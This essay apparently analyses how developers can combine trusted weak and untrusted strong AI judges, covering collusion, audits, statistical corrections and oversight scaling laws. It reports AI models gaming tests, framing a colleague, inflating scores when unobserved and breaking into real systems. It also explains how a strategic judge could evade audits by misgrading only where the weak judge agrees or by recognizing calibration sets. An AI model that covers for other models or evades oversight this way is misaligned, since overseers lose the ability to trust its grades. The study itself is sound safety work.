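Correlated errors favour the weak judge even if the strong judge never misgrades on purpose. A strong judge is likely to share the blind spots of a policy from the same family, so its error rate will be higher on that policy's work than on a benchmark of other models' work. In the table, raising fS from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halves the stakes at which the weak judge becomes the better choice. An older model from the same company might share many of these blind spots too, so a developer should measure both judges on the policy's outputs.

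Shared mistakes are only indirect evidence of shared aims. Similar training data could lead two models to misread the same question without giving either a reason to protect the other. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that developers can readily avoid collusion among AI systems that only answer questions. It looks for conditions in which colluding would be a losing strategy even for a self-interested system. If a developer could create such conditions for a judge, q would be low even if the judge and policy were both misaligned.

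### Refusing to rely on a judge that might scheme

A developer who doesn't know q can assume the worst. Redwood Research, the AI safety organization that Shlegeris leads, says the easiest way to be sure that an AI isn't scheming is to note that it is "too dumb to pull that off". A developer who took the same view of judges would set q to 1 for any judge that might be able to scheme. In the original example, the weak judge would then be the better choice once p × H exceeded 0.63R.

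If the developer assumes that the strong judge always covers for the policy, they don't have to guess how often it will misgrade on purpose, which a capable judge could hide in testing. The assumption also makes sense if the developer is trying to show that the system is safe even if its models are misaligned. But it doesn't change gW. The weak judge looks better by comparison, but it still lets through 60% of the sabotage.

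In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed building models that only make predictions and have no goals of their own, then using them to improve the monitors that companies put around untrusted agents. Such a predictor could be as capable as the policy and still have a q near zero, so the developer would not have to trade accuracy for trust. For this to work, the predictor would have to be nearly as good as the best ordinary models, and developers would need a way to confirm that it had no hidden goals.

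### When inaccurate reward makes the policy worse

The formula treats p as a fixed property of the policy, which is reasonable if the judge only measures or filters finished work. But in training, the judge's grades shape the policy, and many researchers think inaccurate grades can misalign it.

Ajeya Cotra made an early version of this argument in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). She warned that training a powerful model on human feedback across many tasks would by default lead to dangerous misalignment, because the training would reward the model for exploiting its evaluators' mistakes. Kenton and colleagues give a similar reason for their work on debate. If a coding agent often gets a high reward for altering the tests that score it, it could learn to act in general as though the ends justify the means.

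To include this in the formula, let pW be the probability of sabotage by a policy trained on the weak judge's grades, and pS the same probability under the strong judge. The weak judge is better when

H × {pS × [q + (1 − q) × fS] − pW × gW} > (fW − fS) × R

With the original values and q = 0.8, the part in braces is 0.81pS − 0.60pW, which is positive only if pW is less than 1.35 times pS. So if training on the weak judge's grades raised the chance of sabotage from 1% to 1.4%, the strong judge would be the better choice however high the stakes. Even at q = 1, pW must be less than 1.67 times pS. The effect of reward errors on p is therefore one of the most important unknowns in the comparison, at least when the judge provides reward.

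Several experiments test whether rewarding misbehaviour makes models misbehave more generally. In 2025, Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AISI, 2026) repeated the experiment with four open models. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings.

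The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One seven-billion-parameter OLMo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but misbehaved in 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three others. Some of the increase in misbehaviour also appeared in models given the same training without any opportunity to cheat. In one setting, the largest model was less misaligned after training than before.

Teaching a model good values beforehand gives only partial protection against later training that rewards harmful answers. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The rule-trained models reached 60% by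 then and about matched the original by step 120.

The rule-trained models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. After a separate round of training that rewarded cheating on code, monitors caught fewer of the rule-trained models' cheats than of the original's. If these results hold more widely, a mistaken reward could raise both p and gW.

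These results show that models learn the bad behaviour that training rewards, but not that a weak judge would cause more of it than a strong one. The rewards in these experiments systematically favoured misconduct, whereas a weak judge's errors may be mostly ordinary ones, like the mathematical mistakes that Wang's judges accepted. Rewarding those mistakes teaches the policy bad mathematics, but it isn't obvious why that would make the policy dishonest. However, the policy in the DeepMind baseline learned to write comments posing as the judge, which is much closer to deception. Developers should therefore check what kinds of wrong outputs a judge accepts, as well as how many.

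A strong judge can have this problem too. Every policy that Kenton and colleagues trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge. They suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless the training prevents it. A strong judge with hidden aims could also raise pS by deliberately rewarding the behaviour it prefers. The ratio of pW to pS could therefore be well above or below 1. To measure it, researchers could train copies of one policy against a weak and a strong judge, then test both copies for misbehaviour on unrelated tasks.

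### What is not known about p and q

Estimates of p rest mostly on judgement. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that models at the time were scheming, and thought the first models able to automate safety research might not be schemers either if they resembled those models. Anthropic investigated four 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. It found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents, or tried to evade oversight, and it attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. This is some evidence that p is low for disguised sabotage. But Anthropic also acknowledged that its testing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, so a clean test result isn't enough to establish that p is low enough for decisions where a probability of one in 8,400 matters.

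Estimates of p can also depend on q. To look for more incidents, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity. If Claude were willing to cover for another Claude model, a search like this could miss the cases that would show p is high. There is no sign that this happened, but a developer can't use an untrusted judge's verdicts as strong evidence that related models are trustworthy.

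Researchers can't measure q in ordinary use without a policy they know is sabotaging its work. They could create one by training a model to have a hidden aim, as others have done to study cheating, and then ask different judges to grade its disguised outputs. The judges could include a copy with the same aim, the original model without it, and models from other companies. Comparing their grades would show how much q depends on shared training, and adding a weak judge would let researchers measure gW on the same outputs. The results might not carry over to aims that arise by accident, which could be harder to recognize or less stable than deliberately trained ones.

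Until there is better evidence, a developer who is unsure of q can use the average of its possible values, weighted by their likelihood, because the formula is linear in q, provided the other inputs don't vary with it. Someone who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 would use 0.5, and so would prefer the strong judge in the original example. If the weak judge passed only 30% of disguised outputs, the same developer would prefer the weak judge once p × H exceeded about 1.11R.

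## How can a trusted and an untrusted judge be used together?

A developer can have the untrusted strong judge do most of the grading while the trusted judge and people check some of it. If people regrade a random sample, the developer gets a sound estimate of the average score whatever the strong judge's motives, and will probably notice a judge that misgrades often. But the sample would probably miss a single, deliberately chosen misgrade. The other common arrangements take less of people's time, but they depend on the judges making only honest mistakes, and different ones.

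### Passing on the doubtful cases

The trusted judge can grade everything first, keep the cases where it is confident and pass the rest to the strong, untrusted judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind, meant to save money. It also appeals to a developer who worries about the strong judge's motives, because that judge decides fewer cases. If the trusted judge keeps 7,000 of 10,000 cases, the strong judge can misgrade only the other 3,000, and people can concentrate their checks there.

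The scheme assumes the trusted judge is unsure when it is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 cases in which the cheap judge Jev Choice was confident and wrong. Three other language models judged the same cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated Jev Choice's answer. Independent judges would have repeated it about half the time. Passing these cases on to judges like these three would therefore have corrected almost none of them. Training a policy with this scheme makes the problem worse, because an answer the trusted judge confidently accepts earns its reward and never reaches the strong judge.

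Using a judge's confidence to decide which cases it grades can also distort comparisons between models. *Trust or Escalate*, by Jung, Brahman and Choi, lets a judge abstain when it is unsure and guarantees a level of agreement with humans on the cases it keeps. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, warn that abstaining can bias an evaluation if it is related to how well the graded model does. For example, a judge that abstains on hard questions would hide the advantage of a model that is better only at hard questions.

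### Sending disagreements to people

Both judges can also grade everything, with people settling the cases where the judges disagree. In the earlier example of 100 solutions, each judge accepted 80% of the right solutions, but the weak judge accepted 44% of the wrong ones and the strong judge accepted 16%. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 39 solutions. After people graded those, five or six wrong grades would remain, compared with 18 for the strong judge alone. But if the weak judge made all of the strong judge's mistakes plus some of its own, they would disagree on only 14 solutions, and all 18 wrong grades would remain. Real pairs of judges fall somewhere in between.

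A strong judge that misgrades on purpose can avoid review by doing so only when the weak judge will agree with it. The weak judge in the earlier illustration passed 60% of disguised bad outputs, so even if the strong judge passed all of them, people would review only the other 40%. If the strong judge could predict the weak judge's verdicts, it could pass only the bad outputs that the weak judge would also pass, and people would review none of them.

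Developers sometimes use another model instead of people to settle disagreements between judges. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 judged each case independently, and GPT-6 Astra decided every case in which they disagreed on any label. This saves a lot of human work, but a model from the same company as one of the judges decides the hardest cases.

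### Voting

A panel of judges can vote, but correlated errors reduce the information their votes provide. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured a φ of 0.39 for nine judges from seven model families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

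The panel judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same ability. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when the weights were calculated from the correct answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* similarly found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

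Voting works better when the judges err in opposite directions. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had four judges grade customer-service conversations by two older agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On retail tasks, Claude's true success rate was 9 points higher. Three judges put its lead at 11 to 21 points, while the fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 18 points ahead, partly because it penalized Claude for breaking a procedural rule that didn't count toward the official score. When Li counted a conversation as a success only if at least three of the four judges accepted it, the estimated gap was off by 0.5 points. On coding tasks, the judges tended to err in the same direction, and a majority vote did no better than a typical single judge.

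A majority vote is also the wrong rule if only one judge on the panel is trusted, because two untrusted judges can outvote it. A developer can instead accept an output only if both the trusted judge and an untrusted judge accept it. If the two judges from the example make independent errors, this rule would accept only 7% of wrong solutions but also reject 36% of right ones. That could be worthwhile in training, where accepting a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a right one.

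### Correcting the strong judge's average

In the remaining arrangement, the strong judge grades everything, and the trusted judge and people regrade a random sample. The developer can then use those grades to correct the strong judge's average grade.

The simplest way is the correction from medical testing that Lee and colleagues apply to judges, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

share right = (observed − false acceptance) / (true acceptance − false acceptance)

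Here "observed" is the pass rate the judge reports, true acceptance is the share of right answers it passes, and false acceptance is the share of wrong answers it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the observed rate as the sum of the right and wrong answers passed, then solving for the share that is right. If a judge passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a reported pass rate of 55% means that (0.55 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30), or 50%, of the answers are right.

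The formula works only while the error rates stay the same. Suppose the developer trains the policy further and it learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, without becoming any more accurate:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's false acceptance rate | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 55% | 75% |
| Pass rate corrected with the old error rates | 50% | 90% |

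The stale correction is further from the truth than the judge's own figure. It removes the judge's old bias but divides the new bias by the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.50, which doubles it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens in any comparison of two models that uses one set of error rates for both. On biology questions, the difference for one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. In the subject where the problem was worse, sharing the error rates made the better model appear worse with high confidence.

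Li measured how much this matters when a developer upgrades an agent, using 35 public versions of one coding agent that differed mainly in the underlying model. Three judges compared 20 pairs of old and new versions, and hidden tests on 250 programming issues gave the true results. The judges' estimates of the difference between old and new were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old one raised the average error to 19.5 points, and it increased the error in 59 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair. The judges' false acceptance rates varied too much between agents to be reused, ranging from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol.

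A small fresh sample is enough to reveal a change as large as the one in the table. Among 20 wrong answers, the judge would pass about 6 at the old rate and about 14 at the new one. If half of all answers are wrong, people would need to regrade only about 40 random answers to find 20 wrong ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* also combines a judge with a human-graded sample, but it never assumes that the judge's error rates are stable. It starts from the judge's average and adjusts it by the judge's average error in the sample:

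estimate = judge's average on the ungraded outputs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) in the sample

Suppose that, after the change in the table, the judge grades 100,000 answers and passes 75%. People regrade a random 400, passing 200 where the judge passed 300. Their pass rate is 25 points lower, so the estimate is 75% minus 25 points, or 50%, which is correct. People's grades show the judge's current errors, however they arose. The method therefore gives an unbiased average even if the judge misgrades on purpose, provided the sample is random and the judge can't tell which answers are in it.

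A poor judge adds noise, however, and can make the estimate less precise than the 400 human grades alone. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge's grades a weight that depends on how closely they follow the human ones. If their correlation is ρ, and the judge has graded far more outputs than people have, the judge's help is equivalent to multiplying the number of human grades by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

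For the judge in the table, ρ² is about 0.25 before the change, so combining its grades with 400 human grades gives the same precision as about 535 human grades alone. The 95% margin of error falls from 4.9 points to 4.2. After the change, ρ² is only 0.013 and the margin stays at 4.9. The stale correction is then wrong by 40 points, while prediction-powered inference stays correct but gets almost no extra precision from the judge.

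Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on this gain. If the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the graded model is right, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human grades needed. This holds for every unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box, however many outputs the judge grades.

For example, suppose a frontier model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and a judge that is also right 90% of the time catches all 10 wrong answers but mistakenly rejects 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are false alarms, so people still have a lot to sort through. With ρ² at 0.44, 100 human grades combined with the judge's grades estimate the model's accuracy about as precisely as 180 human grades alone. The judge would help less if some of its 10 mistakes were wrong answers it accepted.

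In tests by Dorner and colleagues, judges that gave right-or-wrong verdicts produced a gain of more than a factor of two only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the gain also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge. The gain was often far below two, and they report that it rarely exceeded 1.5 in earlier studies by others. It was even smaller for Li's coding agents. With 80 tasks run on both versions of an agent, human-style ground truth alone gave an interval 14.9 points wide, and adding the judge with PPI++ narrowed it to 14.2. A judge helps less when comparing two versions than when scoring one, because the versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks and the judge has to get the few differences right.

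The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialized judge. It also weakens when the judge is better than the policy. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could multiply the value of human grades by up to four. This is a reason to use the strong judge for measurement, since prediction-powered inference corrects the average even if the judge is untrustworthy.

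The trusted judge can act as a middle layer between the strong judge and people. It can regrade several thousand of the strong judge's outputs, and people can regrade a few hundred of those. If only the trusted judge did the checking, the estimate would move towards that judge's own pass rate, including its errors.

### Assuming only bounds on the error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, take a position between these two methods. They assume that each of the judge's error rates lies within a range, rather than fixing the rates or leaving them completely free, and they use the human-graded sample to choose the range.

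Suppose people find 20 wrong answers in the sample and the judge passed 6 of them. With the default settings, the method would assume that the false acceptance rate is between about 0.21 and 0.43. It would set a range for the true acceptance rate in the same way. It would then search for the combination of pass rate and error rates within those ranges that best explains all the human and judge grades. The ranges narrow as people grade more outputs.

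This reduces the typical error when there are few human grades, because error rates estimated from a small sample can otherwise be implausible. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, Shen and colleagues cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Estimating the rates separately for outputs where the judge was more confident and those where it was less confident cut the error by up to about 30%.

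Wrong bounds, however, cause a bias that more data doesn't remove. When bad outputs are rare, a wrong assumption about how often the judge rejects good ones causes the most error. Bounds from before a change in the policy are almost as misleading as a stale correction. In the table's example, a false acceptance rate of at most 0.43 and a true acceptance rate of 0.80 would imply that 86% of the answers were right, when the true figure is 50%. Developers therefore need a fresh sample for this method too.

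### How many checks it takes to catch a judge

A few misgrades can do serious harm even when the average is accurate, so a developer also wants to know whether the strong judge is misgrading at all. If it deliberately misgrades 1% of items, each random check has a 99% chance of missing. The chance that *n* checks all miss is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. People who regrade 299 random items therefore have a 95% chance of coming across at least one misgrade.

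Checkers can miss misgrades. If the trusted judge does the checking and recognizes only 40% of them, each check has a 0.4% chance of finding one, and the developer needs 748 checks. The table shows how the number of checks grows as misgrading becomes rarer.

| Share of items misgraded | Checks needed, perfect checker | Checks needed, checker that recognizes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 |
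| 0.01% | 29,956 | 74,892 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of items misgraded and hardly at all on the total, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. A developer with a million graded items needs about as many checks as one with 50,000. But if the strong judge misgrades just one of 10,000 items, a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it. People would have to regrade 9,500 items to have a 95% chance. Random checks therefore suit work where harm builds up over many misgrades. For the few decisions where one bad output could be disastrous, people have to check every item.

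A wrong grade may also be an honest mistake rather than a deliberate one. The strong judge in the example of 100 solutions made 18 honest mistakes, so 299 checks would find about 54 honest errors and perhaps three deliberate ones. To tell them apart, a developer could look for a pattern, such as errors that favour models from the judge's own family, and then have the judge regrade the same items with different stated consequences, as in the experiments on motives. The 299 checks are enough on their own only if the judge makes almost no honest mistakes on the task.

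### Random, fresh and unannounced

The calculation assumes that every item is equally likely to be checked and that the judge cannot tell which items people will check. Some judges in the peer-preservation experiments inflated scores only when they believed nobody was watching. A developer should therefore choose the sample after the strong judge has finished grading, and give the audited items the same format and instructions as the others.

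Rechecking the same items each time is a common shortcut. Li notes that monitoring tools re-score a frozen set of human-graded outputs to see whether a judge has changed. This can't detect new errors on a new policy's outputs, because the set doesn't include them, and a capable judge might learn to recognize the set. Another option is to check only suspicious items, such as those where two judges disagree, but a strategic judge can avoid looking suspicious. A developer can safely check important items more often, as long as every item has some chance of being checked and the results are weighted by the inverse of that chance.

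Methods built for honest errors often fail against strategic ones because they learn how a judge errs in one setting and assume it errs the same way in another. A strategic judge can behave well on a calibration set it recognizes and misgrade elsewhere, so both the error-rate correction and the bounds would start from the wrong figures. Trust functions, which predict from a model's internal state whether its label is right, have the same weakness if they were trained only on honest mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones on the calibration set, then accepts 30% of wrong answers in use. If half the answers are right, the corrected estimate is 62.5% instead of 50%, and the calculation doesn't reveal the error.

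### Scoring judges on their audits and on one another

An audit can also give a judge a reason to be honest. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies models that might misreport because their reports affect what they receive. Its schemes score each model on a small audited sample with a proper scoring rule, which gives a model the highest expected score when it reports the probability it really assigns. They divide each score by the probability of an audit. If the developer audits 5% of reports, each audited score counts twenty times, so the expected total is the same as if every report were audited. One scheme also subtracts whatever benefit the model gained from its report.

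This still requires ground truth for some items. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that, under certain conditions, a designer can get honest reports by scoring models only against one another's reports.

Their simplest example translates easily into grading. Suppose half of all solutions are right, and neither of two judges ever finds a flaw in those. When a solution is wrong, exactly one of the judges, at random, finds the flaw. A judge that finds no flaw should then expect the other to have found none with a probability of 2/3. A judge that finds one knows that the other found none. Both judges would rather accept everything. The designer scores each judge's report with this table:

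| The judge reports | Other judge reports no flaw | Other judge reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| A flaw | 1 | −1 |

If the other judge is honest, a judge that found no flaw has an expected reward of 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a flaw. A judge that found a flaw gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. The reward for honesty is 2/9 higher in both cases. The designer also subtracts from each judge's reward the benefit it gets from a solution being accepted. A solution is accepted only if both judges report no flaw.

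Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any number of models and any rule the models can carry out. Each model's beliefs about the others must depend on what it privately knows or wants, the designer must know what those beliefs would be, and the rewards must be large enough. The last condition matters if a judge has a lot to gain by misreporting. In the example, if a judge could gain up to 10 units, the designer would have to multiply the scores by at least 45.

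The result shows what peer scoring can achieve in principle, but a developer rarely knows what a judge with hidden aims expects of other judges. Scores also influence only a judge that wants a high score or is still in training, and a model with hidden aims might want something else more. Bergemann and colleagues describe experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2026) in which the designer doesn't need to know the models' beliefs, because an expert model predicts one model's answer from another's. Training on these scores recovered most of the accuracy that models had lost through training to deceive. The training worked better when the scored models were larger relative to the expert, which is encouraging for a developer whose trusted model is small.

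Another of the proofs concerns judges with opposite biases. Suppose one judge is biased toward grades two points too high and the other toward grades two points too low. If the designer knows how the two biases are related, but not how large they are, it can make each judge's reward depend on the difference between their grades. That difference reveals the biases, and the rewards then cancel them. With one choice of settings, both judges' grades end up within 0.2 points of the right one, and the designer can make the error as small as it likes. But the method requires both judges to know the right grade and the designer to know how their biases are related. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to design the rewards when the biases are unrelated.

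None of this rules out collusion in peer scoring, because the proof shows only that honesty is one stable outcome. In the two-judge example, another stable outcome is for one judge always to report a flaw and the other never to report one, whatever they find. The first judge then scores 1 every time and would get 7/9 by switching, while the second scores 1/9 and would get −1 by switching. The designer would reject every solution. A developer who had people regrade 40 random solutions would soon notice, since about half would turn out to be right.

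## Does the cost grow as the evaluated models improve?

A trusted judge must be able to tell good work from bad even as the evaluated models improve. The accuracy lost by relying on one need not grow, because developers can regularly replace it with a newer model. If the judge stays a year behind the newest evaluated model and progress is steady, the difference in ability between them stays the same. But several measures suggest that models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before, and there is little sign that developers have become quicker at deciding which models to trust, so the gap may be widening.

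### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well models oversee others that are more capable. They borrowed the Elo rating from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. The overseer, which they call the Guard, plays against a model that is trying to get past it, the Houdini. If their ratings are G and H, then

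Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. It wins 36% of the time when it is 100 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Every model played both roles in each game and received a separate rating for each role. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with a measure of general ability, the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to follow general ability in three phases. At first a model is too weak to play, so getting somewhat smarter doesn't help. Then its skill rises roughly in a straight line as its general ability increases. Eventually it plays as well as possible, and getting smarter no longer helps.

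The researchers checked this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers had models write programs to play the game, and all three phases appeared. The weakest models' programs played badly, better models wrote better programs, and above a certain level the models had found the winning strategy and stopped improving.

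### Four oversight games

The main experiments used four games that stand in for real oversight. The last column gives the overseer's chance of success when the model it oversees is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's skill as models improve | Opponent's skill as models improve | Success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
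| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Rises slowly | Rises faster, from a lower start | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated company | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

At 400 points, oversight mostly failed in three games and was barely better than guessing in the fourth, debate. The debate result looks much better than the others, but a judge that picks a debater at random is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

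The researchers extrapolated these success rates from lines fitted to the models' Arena ratings. The models listed in the blog version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* had ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The models are also old by now, and they tried to deceive the overseer only because they were prompted to.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a judge grading disguised sabotage, and the only one where the opponent gains more from general ability than the overseer does. However, stronger models won more often because their backdoors were more likely to work. Among working backdoors, theirs were no more likely to fool the overseer. Today's frontier models can presumably all write a working backdoor in a short program, so that advantage may no longer exist. Whether they have since become better at hiding backdoors is a separate question,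 and it matters more for a trusted judge.

### Chains of overseers

A developer could avoid a large gap by splitting it into steps. The trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the newest policy. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. The success rates in the table already reflect the best number of steps for each game.

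A chain of overseers works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a model is 400 points ahead of its overseer, in a game that would be even if both sides were equally able. Direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each step succeeds 24% of the time and the whole chain only 6%. With four steps of 100 points, the chain succeeds less than 2% of the time. In an even game, adding steps lowers the overall chance of success, even though each step covers a smaller gap.

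Extra steps help when overseeing is easier than evading. Suppose an overseer has a 300-point advantage in the game over an equally able opponent, and the newest policy is 600 points ahead of the trusted model in general ability.

| Steps | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 64% | 26% |
| 4 | 70% | 24% |
| 5 | 74% | 22% |

A three-step chain works best here, but it still succeeds only about 25% of the time. If the overseer's advantage were 600 points instead of 300, the best chain would succeed 75% of the time.

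One failed step ruins the chain because the model that got past its overseer becomes the next overseer. If the second model has hidden aims, it can approve a third model that shares them, and the original trusted model is too weak to notice. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues note that failures in real oversight could affect one another and make the overall result better or worse. Correlated errors like those judges make on benchmarks could easily make it worse.

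Developers may end up building such a chain without planning it. The best guess of Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind is that developers will use the current generation of AI systems to provide the reward for training the next. People would write the rules of the debates between models and audit the results, but wouldn't grade most of the work themselves. This would keep the gap between judge and policy down to one generation. But each judge would have been trained by the previous one, so a failure in one generation could carry over into the next.

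Engels and colleagues also calculate how the risk accumulates if developers repeat the process indefinitely. If each new generation has a 5% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of having avoided one falls below half after 14 generations. That takes a little over four and a half years if a generation lasts four months, and half as long if it lasts two. Faster progress therefore adds risk even when the gap at each step stays the same.

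### From a lag in months to a gap in ability

A developer can estimate how far behind a trusted judge is with a simple product:

gap in ability = lag in months × gain in ability per month

The lag is the time between the newest trusted judge and the newest policy. Suppose it is 12 months and models gain 15 Arena points a month, so the gap is 180 points. The ratings in the blog post imply roughly that rate for Google's models, which rose from 1131 points (Gemini Pro, December 2023) to 1356 (Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025). If the judge and the policy would be evenly matched at equal ability, and each gains one point of skill at the game for each point of general ability, the judge wins 26% of the time. If models improved three times as fast, the gap would be 540 points and the judge would win 4% of the time.

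The table also shows what happens if judging is easier than evading the judge, so that the judge has a 300-point head start.

| Lag | Gain per month | Gap | Judge wins, even game | Judge wins, 300-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 0 | 50% | 85% |
| 4 months | 15 | 60 | 41% | 80% |
| 12 months | 15 | 180 | 26% | 67% |
| 24 months | 15 | 360 | 11% | 41% |
| 4 months | 45 | 180 | 26% | 67% |
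| 12 months | 45 | 540 | 4% | 20% |

These percentages are the judge's chances of winning against a model that is trying to get past it. A judge that wins 26% of such contests may still grade most ordinary answers correctly.

The cost of the trusted judge is the difference between its row and the first row, where the judge is as able as the policy. With a 12-month lag and the slower pace, the cost is 24 percentage points in an even game and 18 with the head start. At triple the pace, it rises to 46 points in an even game and 65 with the head start. An easy judging task reduces the cost of a small ability gap, but most of this protection disappears once the gap exceeds the head start. The cost is then higher than in an even game because a judge as able as the policy would still do well on the easy task.

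If trusted judges stay a fixed number of months behind the evaluated models, and models improve at a constant rate, the gap between them stays the same however capable models become. If that rate triples, a developer has to cut the lag from 12 months to four to keep the gap at 180 points.

The same reasoning works with other measures of ability. The LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) looks at METR's index of Anthropic's models, in which the trend rises 29 points a year. At that rate, a gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points equals about three weeks of progress, and a trusted judge 15 points below the newest policy would be about six months behind it.

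### How fast are policies improving?

OpenAI's models have recently been improving much faster on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it has any further training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of the models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

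Pretraining loss is a poor measure of a finished model's ability, so the sevenfold speedup doesn't show that a trusted judge 12 months behind is now hopelessly outmatched. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges it tested the models on a small amount of text.

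Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a METR research note, reports that two indexes of models' overall capabilities show no corresponding change of pace at that time. The sevenfold figure also depends on how the trend is fitted, and other reasonable fits give anything from fourfold to tenfold. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so the indexes can rise steadily while the loss moves in jumps.

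The sudden fall in loss may also be a one-off. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of accumulated research into a single model around March 2026. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

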